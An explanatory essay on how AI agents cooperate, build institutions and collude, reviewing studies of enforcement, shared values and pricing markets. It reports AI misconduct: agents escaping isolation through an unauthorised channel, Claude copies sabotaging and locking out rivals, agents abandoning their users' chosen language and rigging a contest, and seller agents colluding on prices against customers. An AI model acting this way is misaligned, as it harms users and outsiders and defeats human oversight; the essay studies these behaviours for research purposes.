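Suppose generous agents give humans half of their beer and selfish agents give nothing. If everyone trades with everyone, the selfish agents have twice as much to invest, so they take over. The generous agents can respond by refusing to trade with selfish ones. If a fraction *q* of the population is generous, a generous agent finds a willing partner with probability *q* and then invests half its beer, so it invests *q*/2 on average. A selfish agent can trade only with other selfish agents, so it invests 1 − *q* on average. The generous agents therefore grow faster than the selfish ones only if *q* is more than two-thirds.

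Chassang's simulations fit this pattern fairly well. Agents that shared with humans and traded with everyone quickly disappeared. Those that refused to trade with selfish agents lasted longer but also collapsed. The strictest agents, which traded only with each other, lasted longer still but collapsed more steeply once enough selfish agents had appeared. "Pragmatic" enforcers did best. They shared with humans and excluded others only while they were a large enough majority, so they didn't ruin themselves when outnumbered.

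In human institutions, punishing cheats can lead to cooperation that strengthens the whole group, whereas giving beer to humans never helps AI agents expand. An institution meant to serve people outside the group may therefore need support that a market among the group's own members does not.

The result depends on agents multiplying when they gain resources, which operators might prevent. Chassang notes that official accounts of July's attack on Hugging Face do not suggest that the agents copied themselves. The simulation also lets enforcers read other agents' principles, which people cannot do with their business partners. Designers could make AI agents' constitutions readable, but they would need to ensure that each agent follows the constitution it displays.

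### Who designs and upholds the rules

Kant himself gave a reason to doubt the fourth premise. He thought a lawful state could begin only with force, and that whoever held power would not let the people decide the laws. Chai raises a similar worry about AI. Legislators write loopholes for their supporters, regulators come to serve the firms they oversee, and the designers of AI systems have interests and blind spots of their own. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that as long as people bear the consequences of agent institutions, they should have a say in which values those institutions embed, even if AI systems become able to design and run them.

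Madison proposed dividing power so that no single person or branch had to be trustworthy. He argued that the members of each branch should have as little influence as possible over appointments to the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Since the legislature tends to dominate, he also wanted to split it into two chambers chosen in different ways.

Evans and colleagues propose a similar division for AI. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and an AI in the judicial branch could check whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. But if the labour department and the company license their models from the same developer, that developer has in effect appointed both the auditor and the system it audits, and it profits if the audit finds nothing. To pass Madison's test, the department would need a model from a different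 supplier, and the company should have no say in choosing it.

Dividing power makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy, because no single designer has to be trustworthy. But someone still has to be able to impose the division, and the developers of the strongest models may have little reason to accept it.

### Seven principles for agent institutions

Törnberg draws seven design principles from research on human institutions. He treats them as hypotheses to test rather than assuming that rules made for people will work for agents. His main example is machine science, in which AI agents write and review research.

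| Principle | How a scientific institution could apply it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them on submissions | Superficial reviews, collusion, and barriers for newcomers |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their powers by performing well, give reasons, and face independent appeals | Conformity, and too much power for established editors |
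| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and a separate process decides how much attention it deserves | Poor coordination between the two |
| Judgements are varied and independent | Reviewers come from different operators and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Agents share less useful information |
| Errors are open to criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and replications and challenges earn rewards | Noise and strategic challenges |
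| People set the direction | People choose research goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue measurable progress and miss unexpected discoveries |
| The institution learns | Designers compare rules in experiments and revise them under human oversight | Rules that work separately may fail together |

As an example of the first principle, suppose each paper needs three reviews, submitting it takes three credits, and each review earns one credit. An operator that submits 1,000 papers must also supply 3,000 reviews, so reviewing keeps up with submissions. The operator's agents could still write useless reviews, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, although that adds more work for someone to do well.

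Researchers could test such rules by giving two groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, but making reviewing compulsory in one group and voluntary in the other. They could plant known errors in some papers and count how many each group finds. They can rarely run such experiments on human institutions, because countries or companies with different rules also differ in their members, resources and history. The Cournot test in the previous section was a small experiment of this kind, in which the same pairings of models played under three sets of rules.

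Törnberg would measure what a group can achieve separately from whether it stays within its authorised purpose, because a rule can improve one and damage the other. He cites the July security test, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, which made them more capable but also helped them pursue aims nobody had given them. Judged by output alone, this coordination would have looked like a success.

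Experiments with matched populations would give much better evidence for the third premise than analogies with people. But the results might not last, since a rule that works for one generation of models could fail with the next. And no experiment can settle whether an institution's goals are legitimate, as Törnberg acknowledges.

Törnberg has also built MoltJournal, a scientific journal that research agents use through a programming interface. It applies the first five principles in the table. Each contribution belongs to a lasting operator and carries a record of the model behind it. The journal's rules are in a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions, and a public log records activities and decisions. Törnberg runs the journal and has not yet reported any results from it, so it shows that such an institution can be built but not that it produces good science.

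### Costs and property rights

Chai relies on economics more heavily than Törnberg does, and applies it to the parts of a single AI system instead of to separate agents. In the proposed design, five modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation compete for computing resources. Each module has something like a property right, because it can use the resources it earns by performing well and the others can't take them. Separate accounts also make it possible to tell which module caused a failure.

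The design aims to make bad behaviour less rewarding than good behaviour. Suppose a made-up answer would please the user and take little computation. The knowledge module detects that the answer contradicts its stored facts, and the modules responsible receive fewer resources in later rounds. Chai compares RLHF to a city where a police officer has to supervise every transaction, and this design to a city where clear property rights make most people behave well without supervision.

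People would still choose the modules, set how strongly each one restrains or supports the others, and watch for trouble, such as the rules module's share of resources falling to almost nothing. Törnberg also gives people a lasting role, but his institutions depend on public records, reviews and appeals, while Chai's system depends mainly on costs.

Property rights are easier to establish inside one system, where a single designer decides what belongs to which module. Agents with different owners would first have to agree on who owns what, or accept someone's authority to decide. Penalties also depend on detection. If the knowledge module has no stored facts on a subject, a made-up answer goes unpenalized because there is nothing for it to contradict.

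Chai's paper is theoretical and describes how the design could fail. The modules might learn that bland, noncommittal answers use few resources and never trigger a penalty. The user would then learn nothing, even though each module was following its incentives perfectly.

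## Whether agents need some values in common

Whether Chai's system gives users more than bland answers depends on what goals its modules have besides avoiding penalties. For the same reason, agents with different owners may need more than rules and incentives. The experiments described so far can't settle this because they mostly used language models with broadly similar training, and these models may share values that nobody assigned to them.

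### Ends, procedures and truces

Agents agree on ends if they rank outcomes the same way, as teammates do. They agree on a procedure if they want different outcomes but each thinks the procedure should decide, like rival parties that both accept an election. In a truce, they agree on neither and hold back only because fighting would do them too much harm.

The philosopher John Rawls drew a related contrast in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In an "overlapping consensus", people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One person might support religious freedom because they think forced faith is worthless, and another because they think people should run their own lives. In a "modus vivendi", each side keeps the peace only while the balance of power makes this worthwhile. Rawls's example was Catholics and Protestants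 in the sixteenth century. Both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion, so toleration would have ended once either side became dominant.

Suppose two agents share a server with a capacity of 10 units, and each uses 5. Either can try to seize the whole server, which succeeds with probability *p* and uses up 4 units whether or not it works. An agent that fails loses its share. Trying therefore yields an expected 10*p* − 4 units, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.9. If the agents are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5), each expects only 1 unit from trying, so both keep sharing. If an upgrade raises one agent's chance to 0.95, it expects 5.5 units and will try to seize the server.

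Now suppose this agent also dislikes breaking the agreement as much as it would dislike losing 2. It can expect at most 10 − 6 = 4 from attacking, so it keeps the agreement however strong it becomes. Mild respect for the procedure is enough here but might not be if more were at stake. With a capacity of 100 and the same losses, the agent would attack once its chance of success exceeded 0.56.

### The case that conventions and sanctions suffice

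In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that people live together without agreeing on ends and that AI systems should fit into the same arrangement. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would converge on a single ethics. They point out that many disagreements survive education and debate, such as whether a fair share should be equal or should depend on need, effort or rank.

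On their account, conventions, norms and institutions hold such people together. Members of opposing parties can pass laws without wanting the same ones, because they follow the legislature's rules. People also obey rules they dislike, because they accept the process as legitimate, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it. In a 2025 conference talk, *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield similarly argues that human societies teach people which behaviours count as acceptable rather than giving everyone the same preferences.

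Leibo and colleagues recommend dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators, and letting communities shape the AI systems they use. For example, a mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant, even if both run on the same model.

Punishment and self-interest can give any AI agent that responds to incentives a reason to obey, but habit and respect for a legitimate process work only if training has produced them. Someone who accepts an unfavourable ruling because the judge followed the proper process already holds a value, one closer to Rawls's overlapping consensus than to his modus vivendi.

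Leibo and colleagues partly concede this, writing that diverse societies often depend on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, though they regard these as products of history rather than timeless truths. Their argument is therefore a strong one against the need to agree on ends, but it doesn't show that a truce is enough.

### When the rules run out

The main argument on the other side has two premises and a conclusion:

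1. No set of rules covers every case.
2. In a case the rules don't cover, agents act on their own values.
3. Therefore, outcomes in those cases depend on the agents' values.

Research on contracts supports the first premise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an ideal "complete contingent contract", which would specify an agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

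Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the case, and others because no court could verify what happened. A party may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal something it knows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave similar gaps when they specify what an AI system should do, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to language models.

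Careful drafters will also leave gaps on purpose. Suppose a contract could cover 200 unlikely events, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and causing a loss of $10,000. If each clause would cost $50 to write and prevent an expected loss of $10, the parties should leave them all out. But there is about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) that at least one of the events happens.

The second premise is true only if "values" includes any standards an agent has picked up in training, however crude. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, worry about trading bots that obey the letter of financial regulations but violate their spirit. They propose representing values together with the reasons for them. Unlike an agent with only a ranking of options, one that values honesty because it enables trust could apply that reason in a situation nobody foresaw. They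 acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

Even if both premises are true, the argument doesn't show that agents need *common* values. Suppose a flood delays a shipment and the contract says nothing about floods. An agent that values honesty and another that values loyalty to customers might both warn the buyer. Two agents that value only winning share a value, but they might both say nothing. The argument therefore supports giving every agent values that others find acceptable. Shared values also make it easier for each agent to predict what the others will do.

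### Courts, default rules and a duty to ask

Human contracts usually work despite their gaps, because law and custom fill many of them. A buyer can refuse rotten peas even if the contract doesn't mention rot. According to *Law Informs Code* (2022), contract law often fills gaps with standards such as "reasonable" and "material". Perhaps agents could also rely on such standards, along with courts and a duty to stop and ask, instead of their own values.

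Default rules can fill common gaps with little effort, but they have gaps too. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out that laws and norms are ambiguous and sometimes conflict. An agent following a rule that requires delivery within a "reasonable" time must still decide whether a flood justifies another week.

A court can settle that question, but usually only after the agent has acted. This is good enough when money can repair the damage. It doesn't help much if an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, or if nobody finds out what the agent did.

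A duty to stop and ask can prevent harm if someone is available to answer. Suppose 200 agents each meet a case their rules don't cover once an hour, and a person takes three minutes to answer each question. Answering them all would take ten people working without a break. If the agents recognise only 90% of these cases, they will handle the other 20 an hour without asking.

An agent also has an incentive to overlook a gap if it expects an unwelcome answer. The operator could punish it for not asking, but someone would first have to show that the case was unclear. The duty to ask therefore works best with agents that are already inclined to admit doubt and defer. This inclination is also a value, but agents can share it while wanting very different outcomes.

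### Normative competence

An agent could also fill a gap by working out what its community would accept. Hadfield and her co-authors call this normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. A competent agent doesn't need to share the community's values, as long as it can predict what the community's courts or members would condemn and has a reason to avoid their condemnation.

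This puts normative competence between the two views. Like Leibo and colleagues, the essay starts from self-interested agents that face sanctions. But it argues that rules learned in advance are not enough, because an agent must judge new cases as they arise. The essay distinguishes competence from compliance, which means following a community's rules on principle. An agent that is competent but not compliant might use its understanding of the rules to work out which violations will go unnoticed.

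Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models have this competence. A newcomer joined two established agents to answer difficult exam questions. The established agents followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". When the newcomer followed the norm too, they shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't rely on what it had learned in training.

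A newcomer that could only remember its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even on a frontier model. Adding a component that inferred the norm and rewrote the newcomer's messages helped a lot, but the results varied widely by norm and model.

The researchers then gave the established agents quirks that had no effect on whether they would share their reasoning. In one case, the norm was to use a certain symbol, while individual agents also used a triangle, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer's component inferred that every response must include all four. Models that followed the norm better generally copied more of the quirks too.

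The models kept copying quirks even when the newcomer had a limit of 200 words and some quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering, used up many of them. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective. For the model that was best at inferring norms, accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

The results suggest that an agent entering an unfamiliar market might mistake one trader's habit for a binding rule. They don't show that agents would misunderstand a familiar norm against lying, because these norms were deliberately meaningless and the newcomer usually ran on a small model. Until models get better at distinguishing habits from rules, an agent facing a case the rules don't cover is likely to depend heavily on values it acquired in training.

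### Which values a group depends on

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed agents' values directly. Their simulation, CIVA, starts with 25 GPT-4o agents that must each consume about one unit of resources a day to survive. The agents choose which of three factories to work in, and can message, give gifts to or attack each other.

A factory with *n* workers produces *C*/(1 + *e*<sup>−0.3(*n* − 6)</sup>) units a day, where *C* is its capacity, and the workers share the output equally. The three factories' capacities add up to 25. If the capacities were equal and the agents spread out evenly, the factories would produce about 17 units a day in total, but the agents would need about 25. Each agent starts with only 7 to 9 units, so the community soon faces hard choices.

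The researchers took ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence (care for people close to you), power, security and tradition, and used prompts to strengthen or remove each one. When they removed benevolence or security from every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference.

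They also estimated how easily a community could collapse. A typical community has a stable population size and a smaller size below which it keeps shrinking. The difference between the two is roughly how many agents it can lose before collapse becomes likely.

| Value removed from every agent | Gap between stable population and threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 agents |
| Tradition | 21.4 agents |
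| Power | 11.2 agents |
| Benevolence | 5.4 agents |

As more agents changed, average population sometimes shifted abruptly. This happened when about 25% of agents lacked benevolence, and when about 75% had a stronger desire for power. A designer who tests a group with a few selfish members might therefore miss what happens when there are slightly more.

Some values had both good and bad effects. Removing power made communities more fragile, but strengthening it was associated with more betrayal and deception. Strengthening benevolence made communities more stable, but it slightly lowered output per agent and was associated with more flattery.

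In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues changed the values of every agent in a community in the same way, so the failures did not come from a clash of values. Agents that all wanted power did badly, even though they had more in common than an ordinary mixed group. This supports the view that what the values are matters more than whether agents share them.

The test was also unusually harsh, with scarce resources and no courts or formal sanctions to restrain an attacker. The researchers limit their conclusions to such settings. They also caution that prompts change values only temporarily and may alter several at once. CIVA is therefore good evidence that values matter when institutions are missing, but it doesn't test how far good institutions could compensate for bad values.

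### Diverse values and similar agents

Two other studies looked at groups with a mixture of values. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) formed groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the agents values through stories about ethical dilemmas, let them talk freely for 25 rounds, and then asked each to propose two rules for the community.

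Groups with a balanced mix of values scored higher on the depth of their conversations and the quality of their rules than groups whose members had similar values. Groups with no assigned values scored lowest. Almost 90% of the rules from groups without assigned values emphasised consensus and the common good. In groups with assigned values, 80.3% did, and another 15.7% emphasised individual rights and fair procedures. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose rules about hierarchy and order.

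Huang and colleagues also say that extreme diversity causes instability, but their reported scores keep rising with diversity, even in the most diverse groups. The agents never had to live under their rules or divide anything scarce, so the study is weaker evidence that diverse agents can cooperate than that they have more ideas.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured how diverse such agents are. They told agents to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as people from different countries would, and scored the average difference between their answers from 0 (identical) to 100 (as different as possible). For Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, the most common human answers scored 44.07. The most diverse of 18 models scored 36.12, and GPT-5.4 scored 25.06. Some of the difference between the agents' answers was probably random variation.

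Using a different model for each country raised the best score by only 1.65. When agents saw each other's answers, diversity fell by an average of 1.27 after one round, and it did not recover in later rounds. Agents may therefore start out more alike than their instructions suggest and become still more alike when they interact.

The two studies are compatible, because Huang and colleagues measured what agents with different assigned values produced, while Xu and colleagues measured how much such agents' answers differed. But Xu's results make it harder to conclude from experiments like Huang's that agents can work together without common values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) also questions whether agents take on the values researchers assign them. Agents that seem to manage a deep disagreement may only be acting it out, and values from their shared training may partly explain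 why they can work together.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested what agents do when neither their instructions nor any rule covers a conflict between them. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one Python program in another language. All three worked on the same copy of the program, but each had instructions to use a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours, ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and sorted the results into four outcomes:

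| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, for example by standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict continues |

Every model quickly assumed that the others were deliberately getting in its way. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' work, for example by shutting down programs, blocking access and disguising malicious code as another agent's. Some agents held back. One copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access, but noted that this could harm "real colleagues".

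Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

In many of the successful runs, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But the 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because some of those truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. Anthropic found that the Mythos models' skill also let them use force sooner, so they were not simply better at avoiding conflict.

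The copies in each run had the same training, and presumably much the same values, yet they still fought. Common values do not prevent conflict if agents misread each other or care too much about finishing their tasks. But different models behaved very differently under the same instructions, which supports the argument from incomplete rules. Some of this difference may come from skill rather than values, because an agent has to understand why another is interfering before it can offer a deal.

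A truce between equally capable copies might be a modus vivendi, kept only because none could be sure of winning. In some runs, however, the agents undid a lockout. If the winner gave back access voluntarily, it gave up an advantage that a purely self-interested agent would have kept, which would hint at a motive beyond self-interest. A test with one strong agent and two weak ones would show more clearly whether Mythos 5 keeps the peace even when it could expect to win.

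The experiment doesn't show that better values were the only solution. Each agent had enough control over the shared machine to lock out the others. The operator could have let only one agent change the program, or told every agent to stop and ask if it found another agent working on it. Anthropic did not compare the models' behaviour with and without such rules.

### Settling it with a contest

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 invented their own procedure, agreeing to test how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over. In one of these runs, the agents that wanted Go and TypeScript lost to the one that wanted Rust, conceded gracefully, and abandoned their users' instructions.

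The agents had incompatible goals but agreed on a procedure, which ended the fighting. The contest was not entirely fair, though, because the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping".

Suppose three users each want a different programming language and would gain 10 from getting it. If their agents fight, each agent has an equal chance of winning but each user loses 2, so each user can expect 10/3 − 2, or about 1.33. A fair contest avoids that loss, so each can expect about 3.33. But if the chosen test gives Rust an 80% chance and the other languages 10% each, the Rust user can expect 8 and the other two users only 1 each, which is less than they could expect from a fight.

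Even a fair contest could pick the wrong language, because the fastest version of the program is not much use to a company whose programmers know only TypeScript. The choice of language belonged to the users, and the agents' courtesy to each other did not give them permission to give it up. The agents could have described the conflict to all three users and let them choose a language, or asked them to approve the contest and its test beforehand.

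## Collusion among agents at other people's expense

Cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group. When the Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a contest, two of their three users did not get the language they had asked for. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of outsiders or against the system's rules. Hammond and colleagues note that the word usually implies secrecy, but agents can also collude openly, for instance by matching each other's advertised prices.

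### The same game with a customer added

The prisoner's dilemma in the first section has the same payoffs whether two agents cooperate by checking each other's data or two sellers cooperate by keeping prices high. The table adds illustrative payoffs for the people outside each game.

| What the agents do | Agents' payoffs | People who use the dataset | The sellers' customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 6 | 1 |
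| One cooperates, one defects | 0, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 6 |

In both games, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the agents' total from 2 to 4. The dataset's users also gain 6 in one game, while the customers in the other lose 5, more than the sellers gain. You have to know who else is affected, or what rules the agents were under, to tell the two cases apart.

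The rules matter most when it is unclear whether the agents gained anything. In the July 2026 incident that Törnberg describes, for example, OpenAI agents organised themselves although they were meant to work separately. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) argues that the harm to Hugging Face mattered in this case, not whether any agent was better off.

### Bertrand competition and Anthropic's experiment

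Researchers often study collusion in markets with Bertrand competition, where sellers set prices at the same time and customers choose which seller to buy from. Suppose several sellers buy an identical product wholesale for $10. If they all charge $15, any of them can take every customer by charging $14.99. The others then have the same reason to undercut $14.99, and so on until the price falls to about $10. At that point, a seller that cuts its price loses money on every sale, and one that raises it loses its customers.

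This is the equilibrium when sellers meet only once, so researchers use it as the benchmark for competition. If the products differ a little, some customers will stay with a more expensive seller, so the competitive price is somewhat above cost.

Sellers that meet repeatedly can keep prices higher. Suppose *n* sellers split a profit of *M* equally in each round, and all of them drop their prices to $10 permanently if anyone undercuts. If each round is followed by another with probability *δ*, a seller that keeps its price high can expect to earn *M*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) in total. A seller that undercuts earns about *M* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high therefore earns at least as much if *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight.

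Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a game of this kind, where all had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

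Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's offers. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because competing sellers with the same costs would also match, at about the wholesale price. The important questions are how far above the wholesale price the agents' prices are and what keeps them there.

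### Agreement, signals or similarity

Sellers can reach the same high price by explicitly agreeing on what to charge or which customers to leave alone. They can also coordinate tacitly, such as when one seller raises its public price and waits for the others to follow. Copies of one model may choose the same price without responding to each other, because they reason alike.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Possible test |
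|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Messages about prices or about who serves whom | Remove the channel and see if prices fall |
| Tacit coordination | Sellers react to rivals' public prices | Hide those prices, or force one seller to change its price and watch the others |
| Similar behaviour | Sellers choose the same price before seeing any rival's | Let each copy set a price alone, or replace some copies with another model |

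More than one explanation can apply to the same market. Hammond's group also expects explicit and tacit collusion to become harder to tell apart, because agents can communicate very differently from people. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, give the example of a seller that lowers its asking price by one cent to signal willingness to cooperate.

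*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives clear evidence that similar agents can set the same price without coordinating. In its pricing experiment, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages, and each could see everyone's last 20 prices. The sellers ran on small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Before seeing any rival's price, every Claude seller in every run opened at 2.50 and every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, so prices in a market of four Gemini sellers matched in round 1.

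In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00. That was far above even the monopoly price, which would have maximised the sellers' joint profit, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so an agent's own account of collusion is not very reliable evidence.

Economists often require more than high prices to call sellers' behavior collusive. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) uses a definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, under which sellers collude if their strategies reward keeping prices high and punish undercutting. In the usual test, researchers force one seller to cut its price for a round. If its rival also cuts its price and both then return to the old price, researchers have tended to conclude that the rival was punishing the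 first seller.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found that this test can mislead. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how well each choice has worked. After a forced price cut, 98% of pairs showed the expected return to high prices. But a forced price increase set off the same drop and recovery in most pairs, which suggests that the drop was not a punishment for undercutting. A seller that chose its best deviation would have earned 17.5% more on average, so the supposed punishment was too weak to deter deviation.

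When each seller was paired with one from another run, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. The sellers had apparently learned behavior that worked only with their training partner. These programs are much simpler than language models, but Lee's language-model sellers also rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Their high prices seem to have lasted largely because few sellers tried to exploit them.

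*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them, so it measures prices rather than motives. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but the cause still matters when choosing a remedy. Hiding rivals' prices could weaken a cartel that relies on spotting and punishing defectors, but it would not stop copies from all opening at 3.00.

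### Which groups of sellers keep prices high

In Lee's market, each unit cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. The sellers' gain is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The customers' benefit is 100% at the competitive price and 0% at the monopoly price. A negative benefit means customers did worse than under a monopoly.

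| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' gain | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they were competing. A regulator that looked only at profits would have missed the harm.

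Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but Gemini and Claude together captured more of the monopoly gain than either did alone. Each mixture had only 20 runs, and most of the individual effects of mixing could be due to chance. Still, a market operator should not assume that sellers will compete just because they use different developers' models.

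Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between AI agents reduce collusion more than others. Two copies of the model DeepSeek-R1, both told to maximise long-run profit, charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the gap at 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

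They also varied the number of sellers. Groups of three charged 36% above the competitive price, groups of four charged 11% above it and groups of five charged 3% above it. This broadly fits the theory that larger cartels are harder to sustain, although groups of three did better than pairs. Anthropic reports collusion in experiments with three to eight agents, so this limit on cartel size may not hold for newer models.

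The agents' principals can also encourage collusion without asking for it. In Agrawal's auctions, five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers that could message each other kept asking for more than $90, while sellers that couldn't stopped after the first ten rounds. But the messages did not raise the sellers' total profit, probably because buyers refused some of the higher prices.

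The average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could talk, and $86.24 when they also knew an overseer was reading their messages. Then the researchers added a note from the CEO threatening to decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. The average price rose to $96.26 without the overseer and $96.16 with it. The models date from early 2025, but the result suggests that a warning about monitoring may have little effect when an agent's own principal is pressuring it to protect margins.

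### Agents that think they are alike

Copies of one model might also cooperate deliberately because they know they are similar. Suppose Agent 1 in the prisoner's dilemma believes that if it changes its choice, Agent 2 will make the same change with probability *b*. If both are defecting, each gets 1, and switching to cooperation would give Agent 1 an expected payoff of 2*b*. If both are cooperating, each gets 2, and switching to defection would give it an expected payoff of *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*. When *b* is above ½, Agent 1 therefore expects to gain by switching to cooperation and lose by switching to defection. An agent that reasons this way will cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner.

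Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, Agent 1 should ignore the correlation, because its choice does not cause Agent 2's, and defecting is better whatever Agent 2 does. Under evidential decision theory, Agent 1 should take the correlation into account, because its own choice is evidence about Agent 2's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar each was to its partner, from 0% to 100%, and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change coming by 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

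In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoffs, not the other agent's welfare. But they cooperated on poor grounds, because they hardly considered what the score measured. When the researchers told five of the models which test had produced the score, it made little difference whether the test covered moral choices, personality or expert knowledge. Some models cooperated even when the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%.

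The models also overestimated how alike they were, judging each other's work to be similar on a hard exam where their answers often differed. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2, they averaged 1.62 when they relied on those judgements and 1.02 when the similarity score reflected how often their answers agreed. The overestimate helped them only because their partners made the same mistake. A dishonest agent could fake a high score and then defect.

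If the two agents are sellers, the same reasoning leads them to keep prices high without an agreement or threat of punishment. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. A platform might raise prices just by telling sellers' agents how similar they are.

### The dilemma for designers

The designer of a marketplace may want agents to be able to make agreements and keep them. But the cooperation mechanisms described earlier work on the participants' payoffs, so they can also support a cartel:

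- A channel that lets two agents choose a file format also lets them choose a minimum price.
- A reputation system can warn honest buyers about cheats, or warn a cartel about sellers that undercut it.
- A contract that penalises a skipped data check can just as easily penalise a discount.
- A mediator trusted to act for several sellers can set all their prices.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warned early on that better cooperation can harm those left out and undermine useful competition. Tewolde considers it an open question whether mechanisms can support beneficial cooperation without also helping agents collude, and wants evaluations to cover who benefits and who is harmed.

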